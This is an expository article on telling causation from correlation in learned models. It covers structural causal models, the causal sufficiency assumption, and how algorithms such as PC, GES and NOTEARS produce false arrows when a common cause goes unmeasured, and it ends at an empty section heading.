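# Telling causation from correlation in learned models: hidden common causes, the sufficiency assumption and time

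## What a causal claim adds to a correlation

Two quantities are correlated when knowing one improves a guess at the other. A causal claim is about what would happen to one quantity if somebody changed the other. *Axiomatization of Interventional Probability Distributions* (2023) introduces the subject with the example of smoking and tooth colour. Smokers tend to have darker teeth than non-smokers, so knowing either fact about a person helps predict the other. The causation runs only from smoking to tooth colour, so making a person smoke would in time discolour their teeth, but whitening a smoker's teeth would not affect the habit.

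Statistical and machine-learning models mostly learn from records of what varied together. Whether such a model also correctly predicts the effect of a deliberate change depends on assumptions that the records seldom provide a way to test. Much of the trouble comes from three of them: that no common cause is missing from the model (causal sufficiency), that the model's variables are the quantities on which causes act, and that the model specifies the time each variable refers to. Researchers discuss all three in the same formal language, which goes back to the path diagrams that the biologist Sewall Wright drew in the 1920s and owes its modern form largely to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines.

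### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise stands for every influence that the model omits. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the idea with a job-training programme. Let L be a person's education and motivation, A enrolment in the programme, and Y later employment:

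- L = f(noise)
- A = g(L, noise)
- Y = h(L, A, noise)

Each equation has its own noise term. The equations could be written as ordinary regressions, but a rule for interventions makes them causal. The intervention do(A = a) replaces the equation for A with the constant a and leaves the other equations unchanged. Enrolment then no longer depends on motivation, because somebody outside the system assigned it.

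The assumption that the other equations stay the same is called autonomy or modularity, and it can be false. Wang and colleagues note that giving patients a treatment may change how they behave, or how a clinic measures the outcome, in ways that the model omits.

A causal graph shows the same structure without the functions. An arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and no sequence of arrows leads back to its starting point, so the graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes, and adding an intermediate step may make a direct cause indirect. An intervention erases every arrow into the variable it sets.

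In the job-training model L is a confounder, a common cause of A and Y. It makes enrolment and employment correlated even if the programme is useless. Its influence is visible in the formulas for observing and for setting A:

- Observing: P(y | a) = sum over l of P(l | a) × P(y | a, l)
- Setting: P(y | do(a)) = sum over l of P(l) × P(y | a, l)

The two formulas differ only in how they weight each level of motivation. The first uses how common that level is among enrolled people, because seeing that a person enrolled is evidence about their motivation. The second uses how common it is in the whole population, because assigning a person to the programme tells us nothing about their motivation.

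The probability of an outcome can differ greatly depending on whether we observe an action or intervene to bring it about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on one day in five and cannot tell when. On those days she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of a migraine; on other days each chance is 10%. Bananas have no effect on migraines. On days when Cheryl eats a banana, the deficiency is present 69% of the time, so the probability of a migraine is about 65%, against 12% on days when she doesn't. If she intervenes on her own breakfast, the probability is 26% whether or not she eats a banana, so giving up bananas would not reduce her migraines despite the correlation.

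### Chain, fork and collider

Larger graphs consist of overlapping triples, and a triple can take three forms. To "condition" on a variable is to look only at cases where it has a particular value.

- Chain, X → M → Y. X affects Y by way of M. X and Y are dependent, and become independent once one conditions on M.
- Fork, X ← M → Y. M is a confounder. The independences are the same as in the chain: bananas and migraines go together over the whole year, but not within the days of deficiency or within the days without it.
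- Collider, X → M ← Y. Here the pattern is reversed. X and Y are independent, and become dependent once one conditions on M or on an effect of M.

Selecting on a collider, a common effect of two variables, can create a dependence between its causes. Suppose a gas grill lights exactly when the gas is on and somebody presses the igniter, and that these two conditions are unrelated. If the grill didn't light and we learn that the gas was on, we can infer that nobody pressed the igniter. An analyst who controls for every available variable may therefore introduce a spurious correlation as easily as remove one.

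The same rules extend to paths of any length. A path is blocked if we condition on the middle variable of a chain or fork along it, or if it contains a collider and we condition on neither that collider nor anything downstream of it. If every path between two variables is blocked, the graph implies that they are independent given the variables we conditioned on.

These rules rest on the Markov condition, under which each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect. The condition follows if the noise terms are independent of one another. Causal sufficiency matters here because a missing common cause would make two noise terms vary together. Crude measurement can also violate the condition. If the common cause of X and Y is a quantity but is recorded only as "high" or "low", some dependence between X and Y will remain within each group.

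The Markov condition lets us infer independences in the data from the causal graph. Inferring the graph from the data requires the converse assumption, faithfulness, which says that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. Suppose that raising X by one unit raises Y by one and directly lowers Z by one, while raising Y by one raises Z by one. The direct and indirect effects of X on Z cancel, so X and Z are uncorrelated, and an algorithm that relies on faithfulness will wrongly omit the arrow between them.

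In linear models, exact cancellation has probability zero, but near-cancellation is still a problem in finite samples, where a very weak dependence looks like none. Distributions that nearly violate faithfulness can fill a substantial part of the space of possible distributions, and *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (Camps-Valls, Gerhardus and colleagues, 2023) concludes that faithfulness is a strong assumption. It is best treated as a working rule for preferring graphs that explain an independence over graphs that merely permit it.

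Even with both assumptions in place, data may fit several graphs. The chain X → M → Y, its reversal X ← M ← Y and the fork X ← M → Y all imply only that X and Y are independent given M. Graphs that imply the same independencies are Markov equivalent, and together they form a Markov equivalence class. Two DAGs are equivalent if and only if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same unshielded colliders, meaning colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) restates this 1990 theorem of Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl.

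Structure learning, also known as causal discovery, is the attempt to infer a causal graph from data. The theorem implies that independences alone can identify an unshielded collider and orient some further arrows from there, but cannot distinguish a chain from a fork. Extra assumptions about the shape of the equations or the noise sometimes narrow the class of candidate graphs. With only two correlated variables there is no triple, so independences cannot determine the arrow's direction.

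### Three models with one correlation

Suppose X and Y each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and all noise is normally distributed. Each of the following models fits.

| Model | Equations | Expected Y on observing X = 2 | Expected Y after do(X = 2) | Expected X after do(Y = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | X = noise; Y = 0.5X + noise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y causes X | Y = noise; X = 0.5Y + noise | 1 | 0 | 1 |
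| A hidden U causes both | X = 0.71U + noise; Y = 0.71U + noise | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With suitable noise variances, X and Y have the same joint distribution in all three models, so no sample of X and Y, however large, can distinguish the models. Anyone who wants to forecast Y from an observed X doesn't need to know which model is correct, because the forecast is 1 in all three.

The reasons for that answer differ. If X causes Y, X = 2 produces an expected Y of 0.5 × 2 = 1. If Y causes X, a high X is evidence of a high Y, and the best guess at Y is again 1. In the hidden-cause model, where U also has variance 1, the correlation is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. Observing X = 2 raises the best guess at U to 0.71 × 2, about 1.41, and the best guess at Y to 0.71 × 1.41, which is 1.

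If we now set X to 2 and X causes Y, the equation for Y still contains X and the expected value of Y is still 1. If Y causes X, the intervention deletes the only equation that linked them, and Y keeps its mean of 0. With a hidden common cause U, forcing X to 2 gives no information about U, so U and Y both keep their means of 0. Mixed cases fit the correlation just as well. For example, if X affects Y with a weight of 0.2 and a hidden cause supplies the other 0.3 of the correlation, setting X to 2 gives an expected Y of 0.4.

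An experiment can distinguish between causal models that observation cannot tell apart. Suppose a random number generator sets X afresh for each case. Y and U then no longer affect X, so the graph has no arrows into X. By the Markov condition, X is now independent of everything it does not affect, so any remaining correlation must come from an effect of X. If the generator draws values with variance 1, the correlation stays at 0.5 in the model where X causes Y and falls to 0 in the models where Y causes X or a hidden U causes both. A hundred cases would normally be enough to tell these results apart, since chance alone produces correlations of only about 0.1 in samples of that size. To tell "Y causes X" from "a hidden U causes both", the experimenter has to randomise Y instead, as the last column of the table shows.

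Randomisation is valuable because it cuts the arrows into X from all confounders, including those nobody has thought of. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it still relies on the Markov condition, without which a correlation between random assignment and recovery would be no reason to think the drug caused the recovery. Randomisation also requires that somebody can set X, which is not always possible. Vowels, Camgoz and Bowden (2021), in *D'ya like DAGs?*, give the example of a trial that would force some people to smoke.

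### What it means for a learned model to be causal

"Learned model" can mean a graph that a structure-learning algorithm produces, a predictor such as a forecasting model or a language model, or a learned representation (the internal variables that a network computes from its raw input).

Spirtes and Zhang define a causal model, here a graph with its equations, as true when it correctly predicts the results of all possible settings of any subset of its variables. Fit to observed data covers only the trivial case in which nobody sets anything. All three models above fit perfectly, but at most one is true. When an algorithm returns an equivalence class, only the arrows that every member shares are causal conclusions.

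A predictor is causal if its prediction for somebody setting X to 2 is the expected Y after do(X = 2), regardless of what it predicts when X is merely observed to be 2. A world model predicts the next state of its surroundings from the present state and an action. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, describe when the prediction for an observed action is also correct for an action somebody sets. This holds if the actions in the training data were random or, more generally, if no unmeasured factor influences both the action and the outcome once the state is known. The data must also contain the action in the relevant states. Otherwise the output is, in their words, "only a predictive conditional".

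Neither more data nor a bigger network fixes this. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, proved that suitable neural networks can represent every structural causal model over variables with finitely many values. They also proved that for almost every such model, some network reproduces the observed distribution exactly but gives wrong answers about interventions. A flexible network can therefore represent the right model, but fitting the observed data doesn't guarantee finding it. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, quantified the resulting error for language-model agents that coordinate separate services, such as payment and shipping. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, the squared error under intervention has a lower bound that grows with the square of the hidden factor's strength. The hidden-cause model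 above is a simple example of such an error. For do(X = 2), a perfect observational predictor gives 1 when the correct answer is 0, regardless of how many records it was trained on.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, produced the same failure in image classifiers. They trained networks on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits whose ink hue tracked digit size. The networks made no errors on fresh pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels in 26% of cases, as often as labels based purely on hue did. The set-up is artificial, since the researchers built the coincidence in, but it shows clearly that a network can score perfectly on a test while depending on the wrong feature.

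A developer can also train a model directly on interventional questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes training a predictor on statements written with do(), generated for example from sampled pieces of causal graphs. Such a predictor would at least distinguish observing a variable's value from setting it, though the accuracy of its answers about interventions would depend on the accuracy of the graphs.

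The word "causal" has two easily confused meanings when applied to representations, one of which concerns the world. Kori and Russo imagine a robot that watches a red and a blue block through a camera. The robot's representation is useful for causal reasoning if its internal variables correspond to things a push acts on, such as the blocks' positions and the contact between them, rather than to arbitrary mixtures of pixels. Swapping the blocks' labels or changing the units doesn't make the representation less useful.

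The other meaning concerns which of the network's internal directions its output depends on. Researchers test this by changing the network's internal state and observing the effect on its output. *Compact but Moving* (2026) extends this work to models that run forward in time. These are real interventions, but on the network rather than on the world it models. Suppose that a network has learned to predict Y from X in a world where a hidden U causes both, and that raising its internal copy of X by 2 raises its prediction for Y by 1. The same would happen in a network trained in a world where X causes Y, so no experiment on the network's internal copy of X can distinguish the two worlds.

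## Causal sufficiency: assuming that no common cause is missing

An analyst who assumes causal sufficiency rules out a hidden common cause before looking at the data, which leaves two of the three models that fit a correlation of 0.5. The analyst can then learn much more about causes from the data, but only if the assumption is true.

### Reichenbach's common cause principle

The idea that a correlation needs a causal explanation goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach (*The Direction of Time*, 1956). According to his common cause principle, if two events occur together more often than they would if independent, then one causes the other or an earlier event causes both. A common cause must make each event more likely. It must also "screen off" one from the other, meaning that the two are independent both among cases where the common cause happened and among cases where it did not.

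The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds probabilities to Reichenbach's own example. The leading man and leading lady of a theatre troupe eat at the same restaurants, where the food is tainted on one night in ten. On those nights each actor falls ill with probability 0.8, and on other nights with probability 0.1, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%.

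Suppose a researcher has only the troupe's sick list and assumes that the two illnesses form a causally sufficient set. This assumption rules out tainted food as an explanation and leaves only contagion. Isolating the leading man would then seem likely to protect the leading lady, but it wouldn't work.

A variable can screen off two events from each other without being their common cause (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*). If a waiter made a note whenever the food was tainted and at no other time, the note would screen off the two illnesses from each other as well as the food does, though it causes neither.

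Philosophers have also proposed exceptions to the principle itself. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process yields a chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant exactly when it yields the chemical. When the process runs, the chemical and the pollutant occur together 80% of the time, against 64% if they were independent, so their common cause does not screen them off. Clark Glymour replied that no such factory exists, which is a good answer only if the principle is meant as a generalisation about the actual world rather than a truth about the concept of causation.

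The measured properties of paired entangled particles are correlated in ways that no ordinary common cause can explain, unless influences travel instantaneously. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines accept this but continue with their approach, much as astronomers still use classical physics to compute orbits.

Elliott Sober's objection matters more in practice. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so they are correlated, but nobody thinks they share a cause. One reply is that successive years are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the sample correlation doesn't reflect a correlation in the underlying probabilities. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges, this reply also casts doubt on the theatre troupe example, because an actor who is ill today is likely to be ill tomorrow, so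 successive days aren't independent either.

### The definition

*Causation, Prediction, and Search* contains the standard definition of causal sufficiency. A set of variables V is causally sufficient for a population if and only if every common cause of two or more variables in V either belongs to V or has the same value for every member of the population. A variable is a common cause of X and Y if it has a directed path to X that doesn't pass through Y and a directed path to Y that doesn't pass through X.

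Sufficiency therefore depends on which variables are chosen. In the job-training example, enrolment and employment alone are insufficient, because education and motivation affect both. Adding education and motivation makes the set sufficient if no other common cause is missing. Adding a variable can also make a sufficient set insufficient. A factory closure can be left out as long as employment is the only recorded variable it affects. If the analyst also records whether people move away, which the closure affects too, the closure becomes a missing common cause of employment and moving away.

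Sufficiency also depends on the population. Udny Yule published an example of this in 1903. Suppose that one record covers fathers and sons, 50% of whom have some trait, and another covers mothers and daughters, 10% of whom have it. Nobody inherits the trait, so within each record the parent's and child's traits are independent. If we pool the two records in equal proportions, 43% of the children of parents with the trait have it, against 30% of all children. Sex is a missing common cause in the pooled data, though not in either record alone, where it has only one value. Merging datasets can therefore break sufficiency even when it holds in each of them.

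### Hard cases

The table applies the definition to variables that nobody measured, or that somebody measured badly.

| Unmeasured variable | Structure | Are the measured variables sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| A cause of one variable | U → Y | Yes |
| A mediator | X → M → Y | Yes |
| A cause that reaches Y only through X | U → X → Y | Yes |
| A cause that reaches X and Y separately | X ← U → Y | No |
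| A common cause recorded with error | X ← U → Y, with U + error in the data | No |
| A remote cause behind a measured common cause L | U → L, with L → X and L → Y | Depends on the wording |

Substitution explains most of these conclusions. In the hidden mediator case, M = 0.8X + noise and Y = 0.5M + noise. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 0.4X + noise, a correct causal equation without M. Setting X to 2 produces an expected Y of 0.8 whether or not anyone recorded M. Similarly, a hidden cause of Y alone becomes part of Y's noise, and a hidden cause that acts only through X becomes part of X's noise.

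If a hidden U affects X and Y separately, substitution puts U into the noise of both equations, which breaks the Markov condition. *Minimal sufficient causation and directed acyclic graphs* (2009) states the general rule that one can remove a set of variables from a causal graph by substitution if none of them is a common cause of two variables that remain.

A recent paper, *seq2cause* (2026), gets the mediator case wrong. It infers causal graphs from models trained to predict sequences of events, and it counts missing intermediate events as a form of hidden confounding, using a chain with a hidden middle event as its illustration. Hiding that event would violate sufficiency only if it also affected another recorded event. The paper drops events at random, which will hide some common causes too, but we can learn little from the results about a persistent hidden cause that affects many events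 at once.

Recording a common cause with error violates sufficiency because the recorded value is not what acts on X and Y. Suppose U has variance 1, produces a correlation of 0.5 between X and Y, and is recorded with independent error, also of variance 1. Controlling for U would reduce the correlation to 0, but controlling for the record reduces it only to 0.33. An analyst who believed the record was U would take the remaining correlation for a causal effect.

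The standard definition of causal sufficiency is slightly too strict, because it requires a model to include even remote common causes. Suppose parental wealth affects a person's education, and education affects both enrolment and employment. Wealth is then a common cause of enrolment and employment under the definition, but leaving it out does no harm, because all its influence on them passes through education, which is in the model. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a set of variables need only include the closest common causes, those with a path to each of the two effects that don't meet on the way. Spirtes and Zhang later defined sufficiency in terms of common direct causes, which also allows wealth to be left out.

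### Interventional sufficiency

We can also judge whether a set of variables is large enough by whether it supports correct predictions. A set is interventionally sufficient if some structural causal model over exactly those variables gives the right distribution both when we observe and when we intervene. If a correct model exists over a larger set, every causally sufficient subset of that set is interventionally sufficient, but an interventionally sufficient subset need not be causally sufficient.

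Suppose a hidden number Z is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. X is noise, plus 1 if Z is at least 2. Y is X plus noise, plus 1 if Z is odd. Z affects both variables separately, so the set {X, Y} is not causally sufficient. But whether Z is at least 2 is independent of whether it is odd, so the expected value of Y is x + 0.5 whether we observe X = x or set it, and the model X → Y correctly predicts every intervention. If we describe Z as two independent binary digits, X and Y have no common cause.

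Whether a common cause is missing can thus depend on how we divide up the unmeasured world, whereas interventional sufficiency does not. Interventional sufficiency is also closer to what a user of a model wants, and experiments can refute it. However, we cannot tell from the graph alone whether it holds. A hidden Z with the same arrows but different equations would usually confound X and Y, so we need to know the equations as well. To judge causal sufficiency, a researcher needs only a list of causes and effects, and can often argue about that list from general knowledge of the subject.

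### Assumptions that resemble sufficiency

The **Markov condition** connects a graph to probabilities, while sufficiency concerns which variables the graph contains. People confuse the two because the usual argument for the Markov condition assumes sufficiency. In a sufficient set of variables, the noise terms have no common cause and do not affect one another. Reichenbach's principle then implies that they are independent, and the Markov condition follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that using the Markov condition to justify Reichenbach's principle would therefore be circular.

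Papers group the assumptions differently. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) includes sufficiency in its definition of the Markov condition. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists Markov, faithfulness and sufficiency separately and adds a fourth assumption, that the statistical tests give correct results. The longer list is more useful because any assumption on it can fail while the others hold.

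**Faithfulness** can fail even when no variable is missing. In an imaginary example that the statistician M. G. Kendall used in the 1940s, two-thirds of patients recover whether or not they receive a treatment. Among men, 67% of the treated and 56% of the untreated recover. Among women, 67% of the treated and 83% of the untreated recover. Treatment and recovery are independent overall because the benefit to men cancels the harm to women, even if sex is the only common cause and is in the data.

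Epidemiologists and economists more often assume **exchangeability**, also known as "no unmeasured confounding". For a single effect, this means that among people with the same measured characteristics, the treated and untreated groups would have fared alike if both had been treated, and alike if neither had. Sufficiency requires more because it applies to every pair of variables in the model.

Suppose a lottery assigns job training, and researchers later record each person's health and employment. If an unmeasured illness affects both health and employment, then training, health and employment are an insufficient set, but comparing the lottery's winners with its losers still gives the effect of training on employment. Exchangeability can also hold without a lottery. Suppose parental wealth affects education and employment, and enrolment depends only on education. Education, enrolment and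 employment are then an insufficient set, but comparing people with equal education removes the confounding between enrolment and employment. An analyst who wants only one effect needs to justify exchangeability for that effect, not sufficiency for the whole model.

**Selection bias** comes from a common effect. Suppose half of all people train, training has no effect on employment, and half of each group finds work. A follow-up survey reaches everyone except those who neither trained nor found work. Among respondents, 50% of the trained and 100% of the untrained have jobs, so training appears to reduce employment. No common cause is missing, and measuring more causes would not remove the bias.

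### Why a causal graph may not exist once a common cause is dropped

If we drop a variable from a DAG, the remaining variables may have no DAG of their own that fits. In technical terms, DAGs are not closed under marginalisation. For example, a school allots tutoring by one lottery and athletics coaching by another. Tutoring raises maths marks and coaching raises running speed. General health, which nobody measures, raises both marks and speed:

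tutoring → maths ← health → running ← coaching

If we leave out health, no DAG over the four measured variables implies exactly the independences in the data. Maths and running stay correlated whichever of the other measured variables we condition on, so an arrow must join them. Tutoring and running are independent over the whole school but not among pupils with equal maths marks, because a pupil who needed tutoring to reach a given mark is probably less healthy and so slower. This is the pattern of a collider at maths, so the arrow must point from running to maths. The same argument applied to coaching and maths requires an arrow from maths to running, and a DAG cannot contain both arrows.

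An analyst could keep the arrow from maths to running and add one from tutoring to running. With suitable weights, this graph reproduces the data, but it contains two fictitious effects of tutoring on running, one direct and one through maths, that happen to cancel.

Even if a suitable DAG exists, it may be causally wrong. Without the coaching lottery, the graph tutoring → maths ← running matches every independence among the three measured variables, but it wrongly implies that making pupils run faster would improve their maths.

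Researchers deal with this in two ways. One is to use a richer graph. Vowels and colleagues describe mixed graphs, in which a double-headed arrow stands for a hidden common cause, so the school example becomes tutoring → maths ↔ running ← coaching. One kind, the maximal ancestral graph, also has a separate symbol, a plain line, for selection bias. It is less specific than a DAG, since infinitely many DAGs with hidden variables correspond to the same maximal ancestral graph. The other way is to assume that the problem doesn't arise. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) restricts part of its argument to a strong condition, "graphical causal sufficiency", under which a DAG remains a DAG when variables are dropped.

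### Reasons to assume sufficiency, and reasons not to

The main reason to assume sufficiency is that it lets us conclude more from the data. If a correlation between two variables persists whatever we condition on, sufficiency and the Markov condition together imply that one is a direct cause of the other. Many mathematical guarantees also depend on sufficiency. For example, *Causal Discovery for Irregularly Time Series with Consistency Guarantees* (2025) assumes it to prove that its method converges on the right answer.

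Methods that claim to avoid the sufficiency assumption often apply it elsewhere. Kaltenpoth and Vreeken's *Causal Discovery with Hidden Confounders using the Algorithmic Markov Condition* (2023) assumes sufficiency for the measured variables together with the hidden ones it infers, rather than for the measured variables alone. It also assumes that the hidden variables are independent of one another, and its proof that they are identifiable in a linear model requires each to affect at least four measured variables. These assumptions are weaker than sufficiency of the measured variables alone, and probably more realistic, but they still rule out any further hidden common cause.

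The assumption is plausible in some systems. A circuit's wiring diagram, for example, shows which components can affect which others. In medicine, knowing how doctors chose treatments can sometimes rule out hidden common causes of treatment and recovery. If doctors chose between two kidney-stone treatments knowing only the size of each patient's stone, then stone size is the only possible confounder.

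Most datasets do not come with such knowledge. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a test suite for causal discovery in time series, says that measuring every relevant variable in a complex system is rarely feasible. *Mask2Cause* (2026) names sufficiency as one of the two assumptions that real systems most often violate. The paper on irregular time series assumes sufficiency but acknowledges that hidden confounders are often unavoidable in biology and the social sciences.

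*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) goes further and calls the assumption "inevitably violated" because we cannot observe all variables. But sufficiency permits unmeasured mediators and unmeasured causes of a single measured variable, both of which are common. It is violated only if some unmeasured variable affects two measured ones separately. It is easy to believe that a survey of people's health, income and habits misses such a variable, but this is not logically certain.

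We usually can't tell from the data alone whether a common cause is missing. Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2019), in *We Are Not Your Real Parents*, explain why finding a hidden variable that fits the data doesn't show that a common cause exists. If we can choose the variable's value freely for every case, we can always make X and Y independent given that variable, for example by copying X, even if X really causes Y. They instead prefer whichever model gives the shorter total description of the data, which replaces sufficiency with an assumption that true causal models are simple. Patterns of independence among several variables can sometimes reveal a hidden common cause and so refute sufficiency, but the absence of such patterns doesn't confirm it.

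The harm done by violating the assumption varies. *Mask2Cause* simulated ten measured series, four of them driven by a hidden one, and examined the false links that its method proposed among those four. In a linear system, the false links scored 10% to 22% higher than other absent links. In a chaotic system that imitates the atmosphere, the difference was 1%. These are single simulations with a hidden cause of moderate strength, so they don't show that the problem can be ignored in nonlinear systems generally.

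*Causation, Prediction, and Search* criticises statisticians for including or leaving out unmeasured variables "almost never with any credible argument". The criticism is still fair, and a study that assumes sufficiency should include such an argument. The argument can start with the number of pairs of variables the assumption covers, which is 45 for 10 variables and 1,225 for 50. Randomising one of the 10 variables rules out a hidden common cause for the nine pairs that include it, leaving 36 to argue for.

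For those pairs, the best evidence is knowledge of how each variable got its value, that is, who decided it and what they knew at the time. The assumption is more credible if the data include accurate measurements of the known common causes and the cases come from one homogeneous population. It is less credible if the researchers pooled several populations, used a rough proxy such as a single survey question for motivation, or recorded a changing system without its earlier states, which can also be common causes. It is least credible in data collected for another purpose, such as billing records, because nobody chose the variables with their common causes in mind.

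## How a hidden common cause misleads structure learning

A structure-learning algorithm that assumes causal sufficiency can return a false arrow when a common cause is missing from the data, even if the data are unlimited and every statistical test is correct. For example, the PC algorithm can make this error with three measured variables.

### The SGS and PC algorithms

PC takes its name from Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, and is a faster version of an algorithm called SGS (for Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines). In outline, both work as follows:

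1. Draw an undirected edge between every pair of variables.
2. For each pair, look for a set of other variables, possibly empty, given which the two are independent. If one exists, remove the edge and remember the set.
3. Find every triple X – M – Y with no edge between X and Y. If the set that separated X and Y does not contain M, orient the triple as a collider, X → M ← Y.
4. Orient any remaining edge for which one of the two directions would create a cycle or a new unshielded collider.

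Step 3 works because a set that separates X from Y must include M if M is the middle of a chain or fork, but cannot include M if M is a collider. If step 3 has produced A → M, and M – Z is undirected with no edge between A and Z, step 4 orients the edge as M → Z, because the opposite arrow would make M a collider that step 3 would already have found.

SGS searches for separating sets by trying every subset of the other variables for each pair, which means up to 50 million tests for 20 variables. PC starts with the empty set, then tries single variables, pairs and so on, using only variables that still share an edge with one of the two it is trying to separate. Colombo and Maathuis (2012) explain in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* why, under causal sufficiency, PC still finds a separating set whenever one exists. Two variables with no arrow between them in a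 DAG are always independent given the direct causes of one of them, and a variable's direct causes keep their edges to it throughout the search.

If the Markov condition, faithfulness and sufficiency all hold and every test result is correct, PC returns the Markov equivalence class of the true graph. An edge is directed if it has the same direction in every graph in the class, and undirected otherwise.

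### A false arrow from correct tests

Suppose the true structure is A → X ← U → Y, with these equations:

- X = A + U + noise
- Y = U + noise

A, U and both noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. In the school example, A would be tutoring, X maths marks, U general health and Y running speed. Nobody measures U, and neither X nor Y affects the other. The three measured variables have these correlations:

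| Pair | Correlation | Correlation given the third variable |
|---|---|---|
| A and X | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| X and Y | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| A and Y | 0 | −0.32 |

PC removes the edge between A and Y because their correlation is 0. The other two edges remain after every test, which leaves A – X – Y. The set that separated A and Y was empty and so did not contain X, which is why PC orients the triple as a collider. The output is A → X ← Y, with no undirected edge or warning to indicate uncertainty.

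The arrow from Y to X is false. An analyst who fits linear equations to this graph will get X = A + 0.5Y + noise and predict that setting Y to 2 raises the expected X to 1, but it stays at 0. The fitted equations reproduce every variance and correlation among A, X and Y exactly, so no test of fit can detect the mistake. With 1,000 cases and tests at the 5% significance level, PC will return this graph about 95% of the time. In the other samples, A and Y look correlated by chance.

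The error occurs at step 2. X and Y remain dependent whatever one conditions on, and under sufficiency this can only mean that one directly causes the other. Step 3 then correctly rules out X as a cause of Y. If X affected Y, anything related to X would normally be related to Y as well, but A is related only to X. The only arrow that sufficiency still allows is from Y to X, so PC draws it.

Adding A, a perfectly measured cause of X, made the output worse. With X and Y alone, PC would have returned an undirected edge, as a diagram in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* illustrates. That edge wrongly excludes a hidden common cause but leaves the direction open. With A included, PC gave the edge a definite but false direction.

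*Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which both arrows are false. One hidden variable affects A and X, and another affects X and Y. As before, the only independence is between A and Y, so PC returns A → X ← Y, although no measured variable affects any other.

### Two colliders that need opposite arrows

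We add B, a measured cause of Y, so that Y = B + U + noise. In the school example, B is athletics coaching. The correlation between X and Y is now 0.33, while A and Y, B and X, and A and B are uncorrelated. PC removes the edges between those three pairs, leaving A – X – Y – B.

The empty set separated A from Y and X from B, so step 3 makes both X and Y colliders. As in the school example, this requires arrows in both directions between X and Y. No DAG can contain both, and PC's output depends on the software.

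Colombo and Maathuis analyse this pattern. In the version of the R package pcalg that they describe, the collider processed last overwrites the other, so the order of the variables determines whether the output is A → X → Y ← B or A → X ← Y ← B. A test of fit would catch the error in this case. When fitted to the data, the graph A → X → Y ← B implies a correlation of 0.19 between A and Y, and a few hundred cases are enough to distinguish that from the true value of 0.

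Colombo and Maathuis's variant of PC draws a double-headed arrow, X ↔ Y, when two rules conflict. They take the conflict as a sign that a test went wrong, so they warn that such edges "cannot be interpreted causally". *A practical guide to causal discovery with cohort data* (2021) likewise attributes double-headed arrows in PC's output to conflicting test results. In *Detecting Causal Relations in the Presence of Unmeasured Variables* (2013), Spirtes instead uses double-headed arrows to represent unmeasured common causes.

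If faithfulness holds, a conflict between test results means that at least one test was wrong or that sufficiency is false, as it is here. An analyst who is unsure which applies can repeat the tests on fresh data. A conflict due to chance error will usually disappear, but one due to a hidden cause will not.

### Score-based search and continuous optimisation

Greedy equivalence search (GES) compares whole graphs instead of testing independences one at a time. It scores each equivalence class by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for each parameter. It adds edges one by one as long as the score improves, then tries removing them. Given 1,000 cases of A, X and Y, it first joins A and X, which have the strongest correlation. Adding an edge between X and Y raises the log-likelihood by about 144 if X is a collider and about 91 if the graph is a chain or fork, with the same penalty. An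 edge between A and Y would barely raise the log-likelihood and would add a penalty of about 3.5, so GES also stops at A → X ← Y. With B included, no three-edge DAG fits, and two four-edge graphs score best in large samples. In one, X and A both affect Y, and in the other, Y and B both affect X. They fit equally well by symmetry, so GES returns one false pair of effects or the other by chance.

NOTEARS replaces the search over graphs with continuous optimisation, an approach that Vowels and colleagues survey. It puts the weights of all possible arrows into a matrix W and adjusts them to minimise the squared error in predicting each variable from its direct causes, plus a small penalty on large weights. It also requires that trace(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0, where W∘W contains the squared weights and d is the number of variables. This holds exactly when the arrows form no cycle. In the three-variable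 example, A → X ← Y leaves a total unexplained variance of 4.5, against 4.67 for the chain A → X → Y. Adding an arrow from A to Y to the chain also gives 4.5, but it requires larger weights and so incurs a larger penalty. The optimum is therefore A → X ← Y, the same false graph that PC returned.

The preference for that graph over the chain depends on the units. If we rescale A, X and Y to variance 1, the collider and the chain each leave a total unexplained variance of 2.5. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) explains that methods that infer direction from variances call for caution because rescaling a variable changes its noise variance but not the causal graph. NOTEARS would still fail here in any units, because it can only return a DAG over the measured variables and so cannot represent U.

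### FCI and its edge marks

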